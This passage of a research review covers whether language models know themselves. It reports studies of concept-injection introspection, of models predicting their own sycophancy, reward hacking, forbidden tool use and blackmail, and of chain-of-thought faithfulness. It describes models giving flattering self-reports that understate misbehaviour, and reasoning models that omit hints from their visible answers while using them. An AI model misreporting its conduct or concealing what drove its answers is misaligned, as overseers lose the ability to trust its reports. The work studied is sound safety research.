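Lindsey also tested whether a model treats a word as its own. He showed it a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the model's answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically called it an accident. When he added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations on the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 called it an accident less often. In some replies it said it had meant the word, and invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

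The pattern for the forced word had a larger effect than the pattern for a random other word, so a disturbance alone does not explain the result. When Lindsey instead added the pattern after the forced word, while the model was reading his question about it, the model did not become more willing to claim the word.

So the model's claim that it meant to say the word depends partly on activations from before the word appeared, not only on how well the word fits the conversation. This is some evidence that the model can access its own earlier processing. But an experimenter can change those activations, and after the injection Opus 4.1 could claim "bread" as its own even though it had not chosen the word. Such a claim is therefore better evidence about the earlier activations than about where the word came from.

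It is also unclear whether those activations amount to an intention. Lindsey points out that the model could be using anything from its early processing of the sentence to a late representation of the word it was about to output.

### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

Lindsey's main success rate combines detecting an injection with naming the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) scored the two separately. They tested two large open models on 821 concepts and varied the injection layer. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across layers, excluding incoherent replies.

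| | Reported an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Qwen detected injections best at layer 30 but identified the injected concept best at layer 70. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whereas partial access to the concept should often have produced near misses, such as "toast" for "bread". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever the injected concept was.

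Even a correct name doesn't require the model to have recognised the concept. The bread pattern raises the odds of writing "bread", so a model that has noticed only that something is unusual, and now has to name something, will sometimes produce the right word. Lederman and Mahowald tested this explanation in three further experiments:

- They wrote the concept word into the conversation beforehand, as if the model had said it. This helped naming more than detection at every layer, by up to 17.7 points against 11.4 for Qwen. False alarms stayed at zero.
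- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
- They measured when each guess appeared in Qwen's replies. Wrong guesses came about 12 words in, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

All three fit a model that first registers a disturbance and only later settles on a word for it.

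The detection rates probably overstate what Qwen noticed. Lederman and Mahowald, like Lindsey, found little general tendency to say yes when they asked simple questions. They then asked stranger questions, closer to the original one. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so of itself. Even at layer 30, where it distinguished the two cases, at one injection strength it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such layers, Qwen reported its own injections more often than it said yes to any of these other questions, so it did detect some of them, but a figure like 53.9% does not measure the share it noticed.

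### The mechanism in Gemma 3

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, detects injections (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). They broke the network's activity down into components called features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content or disturbance.

Some features, called gates, push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of others, called evidence carriers, sit mostly in the layers soon after the injection. Each responds weakly to disturbances in a particular direction. Together they suppress the gates, which weakens the default "No" and lets the model report an injection.

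To test this account, the researchers changed the gates' activity directly. In trials with an injection, Gemma normally reported it 39.5% of the time. When they reset the strongest gates' activity to its level in a run without an injection, the rate fell to 10.1%. When they instead copied gate activity from injected runs into runs without an injection, Gemma falsely reported one up to 25.1% of the time.

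Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. When the researchers started Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, Gemma named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detection and naming.

The study gives another reason to doubt that the reports are only a bias towards yes. If a single "yes" direction produced them, adding a pattern and adding its opposite could not both trigger detection. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between their patterns and, separately, the opposite of that difference. In 23.3% of pairs, both triggered detection.

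Gemma learns to detect injected thoughts during the training that turns it into a chatbot. Before that training, it reported a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B released versions from successive training stages. The first version to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one came after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

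Chat training may also hide part of the ability, since it can teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection, but the last layers suppressed them. A model can therefore answer "no" even when it has registered the injection.

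### What would count as introspection

Comsa and Shanahan's lightweight definition of introspection is the easiest to meet. It requires only that a report be accurate and caused by the state it describes. In their example of a failure, Google's chatbot Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described how it wrote it. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comsa and Shanahan think the whole account imitated human writers and did not come from the model's internal states. A model's guess at its own sampling temperature can meet their definition, even if the model infers it from text it has written.

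Lindsey's definition excludes such guesses because it requires that the causal link not run through the model's own output. It also requires that the model represent its state *as* a state. If an experimenter stimulates the neurons that make a model say "love", the model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having recognised anything about itself. Asking whether there is an injected thought partly avoids this problem, because the bread pattern has no obvious connection with the word "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that he has not directly shown that models represent their states in this way.

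In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel require both privileged access and second-order computation for introspection. In second-order computation, the report comes from a representation about another internal state. A model that classifies a film review as positive doesn't meet this second condition, because it uses its internal states without reporting on them.

Singh and colleagues first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who computed a label for each sentence from a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the words' initial encodings, before the network had processed them, did at least as well as the model, so the task did not require access to the activations, although it had seemed to. When Singh and colleagues derived the labels in a way that no longer followed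 the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

Concept injection meets the privileged-access condition by design, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues asked what the model is detecting, since in Lindsey's trials a model that notices anything odd gives the same answers as one that notices a change to its activations. They added trials without injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

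Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added an option for manipulation through text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention. The reports could therefore reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because outsiders cannot access their activations. Those models showed some ability to separate text from injected content, since they could copy a sentence correctly and, in a separate prompt, name a concept injected while they read it, but this is easier than identifying where a disturbance came from.

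Even a perfect score on the harder task would not show whether a model meets the second-order condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the network exceeds a threshold. This rule could be very reliable without representing anything about the network's state. Gemma's mechanism is more complicated, with many detectors feeding into a default answer, but nothing found so far shows that it differs in kind from such a rule.

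The table applies these conditions to the experiments, including self-prediction after fine-tuning.

| Self-account | Accurate and caused by the state | Needs more than the visible text | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it wrote a poem | No | No | No |
| How it added 36 and 59 | No | No | No |
| Its own temperature | Sometimes | No | No |
| Labels computed from activations | Above chance, cause not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
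| Its own next output, after fine-tuning | Sometimes | Yes | Not needed |
| That an injection occurred | Sometimes | Yes | Not shown |
| Which concept it was | Less often | Yes | Not needed |
| That it meant a forced word | Caused by the state, but false about the word's origin | Yes | Not shown |

"Not needed" means that a simpler process can produce the same report. A model can predict its next output by silently running the task, and an injection's direct effect on word choice can lead the model to name the injected concept. The strongest case is the report that an injection occurred. This report requires privileged access and satisfies Comsa and Shanahan's definition whenever it is correct, but it is still unclear whether it involves a representation of the model's own state.

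### From a present state to a future choice

A model's report that something is unusual concerns activations that exist while it is answering, but a prediction of its own choice concerns activations that will arise only when it processes another prompt. The invented model that predicted it would "never" drop a correct answer could have had perfect access to its activations at that moment and still been wrong, because those activations need not contain any information about how it responds to an insistent user.

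To predict its choices from an internal state, a model would also need information about how that state affects them. A model might correctly report that "secrecy" is active without being able to predict whether this makes it more likely to withhold information, or by how much. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusions to injections and suggest that other mechanisms may matter more for a model's knowledge of its preferences.

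None of these experiments tested whether models that detect injections well also predict their choices well. An experiment could look for a link between the two abilities by injecting a pattern that makes a model give way to objections more often, asking the model how often it would give way, and checking whether its answer rises with the measured rate.

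## What models say they would do, compared with what they do

In Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy test, Llama 3.3 70B predicted a sycophancy rate of 0% for itself in each of 23 academic subjects. In the trials it was sycophantic, more often in some subjects than in others.

Sycophancy was one of nine behaviours measured in models with no special training in self-prediction. Two other evaluations, capability and reward hacking, use the same exam questions. Capability is the share of questions a model answers correctly. In the reward hacking test, the exam shows how many points each option earns, and the option worth the most points is sometimes wrong. DiscrimEval measures how much an applicant's demographics change a model's decisions about matters such as loans and parole. MASK measures how often a model asserts something it doesn't believe under pressure from its instructions.

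In the other four evaluations the model acts as an agent. PropensityBench measures how often it uses a forbidden tool under increasing pressure. Two evaluations come from τ²-bench, where the model works for an airline and a customer demands something the airline's policy forbids. One counts the forbidden changes the model makes, and the other counts how often it passes the customer to a human. The agentic misalignment evaluation uses scenarios from Anthropic in which a model can blackmail someone, leak documents or let someone die.

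Six of the twelve model entries are small or mid-size models. The other six are three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each entered once with reasoning and once without. Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen methods of predicting the measured rates. With so many methods, some will do well by luck, so they chose the settings on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored those settings, unchanged, once on a held-out test set. Of their thirteen expectations, nine held, one held partly and three failed.

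### More information, but not about the model

Llama predicted 0% for every subject, so these predictions can't be used to rank the subjects. The most favourable version of the test shows the model each exam question as it appeared in the trials, including the user's objection, and asks it to predict what it will do. Averaged by subject, Llama's predictions in this version had a correlation of +0.20 with its actual behaviour, compared with +0.37 for the average behaviour of the other models.

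The same order appears across the whole study. The table gives average correlations over all combinations of model and evaluation that could be scored.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own answer, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its own answer, after seeing its record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Its own answer, after seeing the exact items | +0.24 |
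| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Information clearly helps. But a model gets no more out of its own record than an outsider does. When Blandfort and Pawar gave the same records to a fixed outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, its predictions reached +0.28. That could just mean that Claude Sonnet 4 is better at reading records, so they also had each of the six smaller models read every model's record, its own included. On average the models predicted themselves at +0.24 and the others at +0.25. (Fine-tuning models on their own records, which they also tried, changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict.)

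Using the exact items raises the correlation to +0.24, still less than a third of the maximum that measurement noise would allow. Asking about AI agents in general does just as well, with a correlation 0.03 higher (95% confidence interval from 0.03 lower to 0.10 higher).

In the last two rows, the +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors, so a group could beat a single model even if that model knew a little about itself. The +0.53 relies on other models' behaviour, which takes a lot of work to collect and isn't available to a model answering a question. Blandfort and Pawar use it to separate shared behaviour from model-specific behaviour, not as a score that self-prediction ought to reach.

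### Whose behaviour the answers fit

A fairer comparison is to score each model's answers against its own behaviour and against every other model's. After models had seen the exact items, their answers about themselves correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of +0.02. This calculation leaves out constant predictions, which count as zero in the table.

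Nearly all the accuracy behind the +0.24 carries over to other models, so it must come from something the models share, such as an ability to tell which questions are difficult and which objections are persuasive. The self-advantage is too small for models to be predicting their behaviour from the items mainly through knowledge of their own tendencies.

On the tuning data, the self-advantage was 0.21 on PropensityBench and 0.17 on capability. A researcher who saw only these results could have reported self-knowledge in both cases. Blandfort and Pawar predicted that the advantage would appear in the same places on the test data, but there it was −0.11 and +0.03.

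Even if a model has a real advantage in predicting itself, that advantage need not come from knowledge about itself. On capability questions in the tuning data, the researchers asked models to predict the results of another named model. The predictions fitted the predictor's own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question apparently makes the model start working on it, which affects its prediction whichever model the question is about. A similar process, in which the model silently runs the task, could explain Binder and colleagues' results.

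When a model is shown the exact items, its answers about itself still have a small partial correlation with its behaviour after controlling for the other models' behaviour (+0.12, 95% interval +0.05 to +0.20). When it is given a description instead, the partial correlation is +0.04, with an interval that includes zero. The +0.12 is consistent with some self-knowledge but does not prove it.

Blandfort and Pawar tested more directly whether the word "you" draws out self-knowledge. If it does, a model should rate itself above AI agents in general in the conditions where it actually exceeds the other models. They found almost no correlation between the two differences, with values from −0.03 to +0.05 across four versions of the questions. They also ran a wording experiment on the six smaller models, using the tuning data. In its third-person version, the personal and general questions scored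 +0.07 and +0.06 from a description, and +0.37 and +0.38 with the exact items. The items still addressed the model directly, so the models may have silently run each one. But a silent run should favour the model's own behaviour, and the self-advantage was small.

### How much there was to know

The next table sets the main correlations beside the estimated share of reliable variation that is specific to a model.

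| Evaluation | Model-specific share | From a description | Exact items, "you" | Exact items, AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.04 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Sycophancy | intermediate | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 |
| MASK | intermediate | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 |
| PropensityBench | 0.62 | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 |
| τ², passing to a human | 0.69 | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
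| DiscrimEval | 0.76 | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| τ², forbidden changes | 0.97 | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| Agentic misalignment | not reported | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 |

Models were best at predicting their own capability, but that score is the weakest evidence of self-knowledge. Different models find the same subjects hard, so there was almost nothing unique to each model for it to know. Predicting capability also requires both knowing what the answer will be and judging whether it is correct.

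DiscrimEval is a much better test because about three quarters of the reliable variation is specific to the model and each correlation is based on 33 conditions. Even so, the personal question does no better than the general one.

The two airline evaluations are less convincing. Both show plenty of model-specific behaviour, and in both the correlation was 0.20 higher for the personal question than for the general one. But each has only seven test conditions, and the correlation between seven pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.41. Averaging over models reduces this noise less than it seems to, because all the models face the same seven conditions. So the advantage could easily be noise, but seven conditions are too few to tell. A larger set of airline tasks would be a good place to look for self-knowledge that this study missed.

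### A flattering answer

Asking models about "you" changes the rates they predict. On the six evaluations where a high rate counts as misbehaviour, models given a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On capability, where a high rate reflects well on the model, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. The shift is therefore towards what looks good, not just towards low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it describes the data rather than confirming a prediction made in advance.

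This bias is measured against the generic answer, which can itself be wrong. Self-reports are least accurate on PropensityBench, where every model answers 0% in every condition and the average understatement is 42 points. The generic answer there is also 35 points too low, so asking about "you" accounts for only a small part of the error. On reward hacking, the personal answer is 32 points lower than the generic one but much more accurate. It is 2 points too low, while the generic answer is 31 points too high.

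Across all nine evaluations, the generic question reduces the average understatement from 19 points to 7, mostly because its errors go in both directions and partly cancel out. The mean absolute error is no better, at 27 points for the generic question and 25 for the personal one.

Part of the shift may occur because models interpret the two questions differently. In the wording experiment with the smaller models, 72% of individual answers to "would you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed to AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar read the items where the answers differed most and found that a model tended to state a policy ("I would not") when asked about itself, but estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents. A policy is a reasonable answer to "Would you do this?", but it is a poor forecast if the model doesn't follow it.

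In a paired comparison, the model reads two situations and picks the one in which it would be more likely to take the action, so it cannot deny both by answering zero. This raised the average correlation from +0.04 to +0.22, and on PropensityBench from 0.00 to +0.21. The models could evidently distinguish riskier situations to some extent, but their denials had hidden this. The ability probably did not come from self-knowledge, because the generic question about AI agents produced a correlation of +0.26 on PropensityBench with the same descriptions.

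### Whether models withhold what they know

The weak correlations might reflect models' reluctance to admit behaviour that they could predict. Blandfort and Pawar tried several techniques for drawing out more candid answers, including the list experiment, which is used in surveys on sensitive subjects. Respondents say only *how many* items on a list apply to them. Some lists include the sensitive item and others leave it out, and the difference between the average counts gives the rate for that item without any respondent having to admit to it. On four evaluations with the six smaller models, the rates recovered this way had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour, with an interval from −0.09 to +0.10.

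Informal language worked for only one model. When researchers asked about PropensityBench in slang and added that models do this sort of thing all the time, Llama 4 Maverick admitted to some misuse, and its answers correlated with its behaviour at about +0.47. The other models' answers to the same prompt were flat denials or noise. Explaining the test in full made predictions worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's predicted average reward hacking rate fell from 75% to 0% once the prompt spelled out that the behaviour meant picking the wrong answer for points.

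Models do suppress some answers, but getting past the suppression rarely uncovered accurate self-knowledge. Sycophancy is a partial exception. Some models consistently rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave way most, so their ratings contained some relevant information even though they were backwards. A researcher who knows this about a model can reverse its ratings, and doing so raised one method's correlation on the tuning data from +0.23 to +0.35.

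These results don't rule out a model that consistently misreports what it would do, however it is asked. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their methods cannot fully distinguish such a model from one that doesn't know what it would do. They were more confident that unreliable answers did not explain the gap, because repeated predictions agreed closely (reliability between 0.8 and 0.95).

### Long tasks and frontier models

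Poor predictions on the agentic evaluations could reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction. A model shown the exact items sees how a task begins but not how the customer or the pressure will develop over many turns. Removing these evaluations raises the scores, but questions about "you" still don't score higher than questions about AI agents in general. The simple average over the five evaluations without long interactions is +0.31 for "you" and +0.37 for agents in general, compared with +0.14 and +0.16 over the four agentic ones.

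Difficulty with forecasting also can't explain the answers on agentic misalignment, because the models saw the complete scenario, including all the emails, and still predicted a rate of almost exactly 0%. Blandfort and Pawar got better predictions on this evaluation by having another model write new scenarios from the abstract description and measuring what each model did in them. This method scored +0.56 at predicting the real rates, against +0.19 for self-report, but it scored only +0.14 over all nine evaluations.

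Frontier models did not detectably predict themselves better than the smaller ones. On the four text evaluations that allowed a comparison, the difference in self-report accuracy was +0.02 (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17). An improvement of 0.17 would be large beside the overall correlation of +0.04, and the researchers had decided beforehand to claim "no advantage" only if the whole interval was below 0.05. Across the twelve entries, self-reports were somewhat more accurate in models that scored higher on the exam questions (r = 0.48, p ≈ 0.12). However, only three frontier models were tested, each with little or no reasoning, which is too little evidence to tell whether that trend is real.

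In nine combinations of model and evaluation, eight of them involving frontier models, the model never misbehaved in the test conditions, so no correlation could be calculated. The main score leaves those cases out, even though a prediction of "never" would have been right, at least for the tests. Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether a model that never misbehaved in the tests would also behave well in real use or had recognised that it was being tested.

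### Personality questionnaires

Other researchers had already found gaps between self-description and behaviour by giving models personality tests. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave twelve chat models questionnaires on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and on self-regulation, as well as tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In people, these traits go with particular behaviour. Agreeable people, for example, conform more.

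About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3 235B matched the human direction in 82% of cases, the only result clearly above chance, while GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because Han and colleagues estimated the associations within each model, across different prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. They also found that chat training makes a model's description of itself much more stable, so there is little variation from which to predict anything.

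The persona experiment avoids this problem because it changes the models' self-descriptions on purpose. Models prompted to have an agreeable personality rated themselves as far more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. A prompt for high self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

Models could fail these tests and still know themselves well, because human traits such as "agreeableness" might not describe anything real about a language model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 questions about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference,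 guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts. 151 people rated a sample of 300, and three language models acting as judges rated all of them. If models' self-descriptions are accurate, the models that describe themselves as more guarded should also seem more guarded to the raters. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. The human and model raters agreed with each other at .51, so the replies did differ in ways observers could see.

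Models' self-descriptions agreed best with human ratings on verbosity (.40), although self-described verbosity hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (.12). For guardedness the agreement was −.14, even though human ratings were most reliable on that trait. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded. With only 25 models, the figures for individual traits are uncertain (the interval for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70), though the low average across traits is more certain.

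Contreras also found that, for responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with ratings from model judges but at only .18 with ratings from people. The difference was barely significant (p = .04), and he treats it as suggestive. If it is real, a developer who relied on model judges could conclude that the self-reports were fairly accurate when human raters would disagree.

His results complement Blandfort and Pawar's because he compared models with one another, while they compared situations within each model. But when Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of agree-or-disagree statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to the one from the questionnaires (r = −.07). Some of the gap may therefore come from the way a model fills in a questionnaire. This objection is much weaker for a test in which the model reads the same items on which its behaviour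 is scored.

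## Explanations that leave out what caused the choice

A model that predicts its choices badly might still explain them well afterwards, when the situation and its answer are both available to it. Many researchers already rely on such explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought. They estimate that 21.7% of them base a method or safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

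By one definition, reasoning is faithful if it identifies every important cause of the answer and correctly describes how those causes led to it. It doesn't have to report every internal step. But reasoning that contains only true statements is still unfaithful if it leaves out the factor that decided the answer.

### The hint test

Researchers don't know all the true causes of an ordinary answer, so they can't check a model's explanation against them. The hint test adds a known cause. An experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, since nothing else in the prompt changed. The experimenter then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

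The usual score is the percentage of answers changed by a hint for which the model's reasoning mentions the hint. For example, if a hint changes 200 out of 1,000 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of those 200, the score is 25%. The other 800 answers don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the test. As Barez and colleagues describe it, one version rearranged the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always, for instance, B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they still wrote detailed reasoning for that answer.

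Those models had no special training in reasoning. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train newer reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of hint to two early models of this type. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to lack of space.

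Young then repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. The six hints were:

- a professor's opinion
- a claim that the model had given the same answer before
- a visual pattern marking one option
- metadata containing the answer
- information about how a grader would score the reply
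- an answer from a leaked or unauthorised source

Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge the hint about their own earlier answer (35.5%), followed by the professor's opinion (53.9%).

These percentages also depend on how the experimenter counts. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got rates spanning 12.9 percentage points. Classification is hard partly because a model can mention the professor, claim to have checked the question independently, and then give the professor's answer. A judge has to decide whether that counts as admitting the professor's influence. The kind of hint matters too. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints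 in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Private reasoning and visible answers

Reasoning models usually produce a long private chain of thought and a shorter answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where one of the same twelve models had chosen the wrong option that the hint pointed to. He searched each text for keywords connected with the hint.

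| Hint keyword in private reasoning | Hint keyword in visible answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In 55.4% of cases, models mentioned the hint in their private reasoning but not in their answer. This rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword. The rate also varied by hint, from 62.7% for the leaked answer to 38.7% for the professor, whom models mentioned in both their reasoning and their answer in 58.8% of cases.

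The 55.4% figure is rough. Some keywords are ordinary words, such as "consistent", "pattern" and "source", and a chain of thought thousands of words long is far more likely than a short answer to contain one by chance. Young's definition can also count a case as influenced when the model would have picked the same wrong option without the hint.

Even so, the result suggests that a model can recognize a hint without mentioning it in its answer. The answers didn't mention the hint in about two thirds of the cases. In roughly four fifths of those, the hint appeared in the private reasoning, which the model had in its context while it wrote the answer. Young suggests that training is responsible. If developers reward only the final answer, a model may learn to leave suspicious-looking material out of it while still using that material in its reasoning.

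A model can have information about a hint without knowing whether the hint caused its choice. To know that, it would need to know what it would have chosen without the hint. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues showed each model a transcript containing a hint and the model's own answer, and asked whether the answer would change if the hint were removed. The hint had made a large difference in half of the transcripts and little or no difference in the other half.

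Without special training, Qwen3-8B said yes almost every time, whether or not the hint had mattered. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always said no. It never said yes when the hint was the user's own opinion, and on exam questions it said yes in 19% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 1% of those where it hadn't. Both models could see the hint but could hardly tell whether it had affected them. They answered without a chain of thought, so reasoning models might do better. Still, Young's divergence is much better evidence that models leave hints out of their answers than that they know how the hints affected those answers.

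### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model computes an answer through many processes at once, and a short written account has to leave some out. Reasoning that omits the hint could still be accurate about everything it includes.

They first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, the reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the answers it had moved. They then gave the models more chances. For each question they sampled 128 replies, kept the n replies in which the answer moved to the hinted option, and counted the c replies among these that mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of k replies drawn from the n mentions it is

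faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With an answer hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, extra chances made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of what the hint test calls unfaithful is only incomplete.

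This measure can give a model a high score even when it rarely mentions the hint. Suppose 20 replies followed the hint and 2 of them mention it. The score is 10% at k = 1 and 76% at k = 10, but someone who reads a single reply still has a 90% chance of seeing no mention of the hint. The score also rises with k whenever some replies mention the hint and others don't, so a rise doesn't show whether the model is compressing its reasoning or is only occasionally candid. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if candour were random, the score would grow in a similar way for every hint. But a hint that the model almost never mentions would produce a nearly flat curve under either explanation.

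Their other evidence is harder to dismiss. They took a model's reasoning that had been influenced by a hint but didn't mention it, and placed that reasoning after the same question without the hint. This made the hinted answer more likely. So the hint had changed the answer partly through the reasoning, which the model had not simply made up afterwards.

Written reasoning can lead to a model's answer without explaining why the model gave it, as an example in Barez and colleagues shows. A model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from the hint and wrote down an intermediate value of 0.8 because 0.8 would lead to 4. A reader who saw only the derivation would think the model had solved the problem.

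Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount of it is dangerous. Their definition supports a stronger reply, because it allows a faithful explanation to leave out a great deal but not the critical factors. The test counts only answers that the hint changed, so the hint was a critical factor and a summary can't reasonably drop it. Zaman and Srivastava are right on a narrower point, that the rest of the reasoning isn't necessarily false when an explanation omits the hint. The rest can also be false when the explanation mentions it.

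### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint

Mayne and colleagues write in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests are harder to use on stronger models, because hints change those models' answers less often and so leave fewer changed answers to score. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

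Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts with no planted hint. In one of their tests, which Karvonen and colleagues describe, a model answers both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". Frontier models sometimes said yes to both. At least one answer must be wrong, and the reasoning given for it may leave out a simpler cause, such as a tendency to say yes.

Barez and colleagues describe other cases from the same work. A model may calculate that one side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value, 13, in a later step without noting the correction. On very hard competition problems, models occasionally made a nonsensical leap and still reached the right solution. The written steps do not lead to that solution, so something outside them must have supplied it.

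Some evidence also suggests that models write much the same reasoning for opposite answers. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models factual questions and showed them a document containing a false answer. In 71 pairs of replies, a model accepted the document's claim under one prompt and rejected it under another. He removed phrases such as "the document says" and scored how similar the reasoning was within each pair. Similarity averaged 0.784 for these pairs, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for unrelated questions. In one pair, both replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer, but one accepted the claim that he was a politician and the other rejected it.

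This is weak evidence because the score largely reflects subject matter. Any two texts about the same astronomer will look alike, whatever they argue. But the astronomer example shows one way an explanation can fail. If the reasoning fits either answer, the reader can't tell from it what would make the model switch.

### An explanation is also a prediction

Saying that a factor caused a choice implies that the choice would have been different, or at least less likely, without that factor. The invented model's explanation that it changed its answer because of an overlooked consideration therefore implies that it would have kept its answer if the user had merely insisted.

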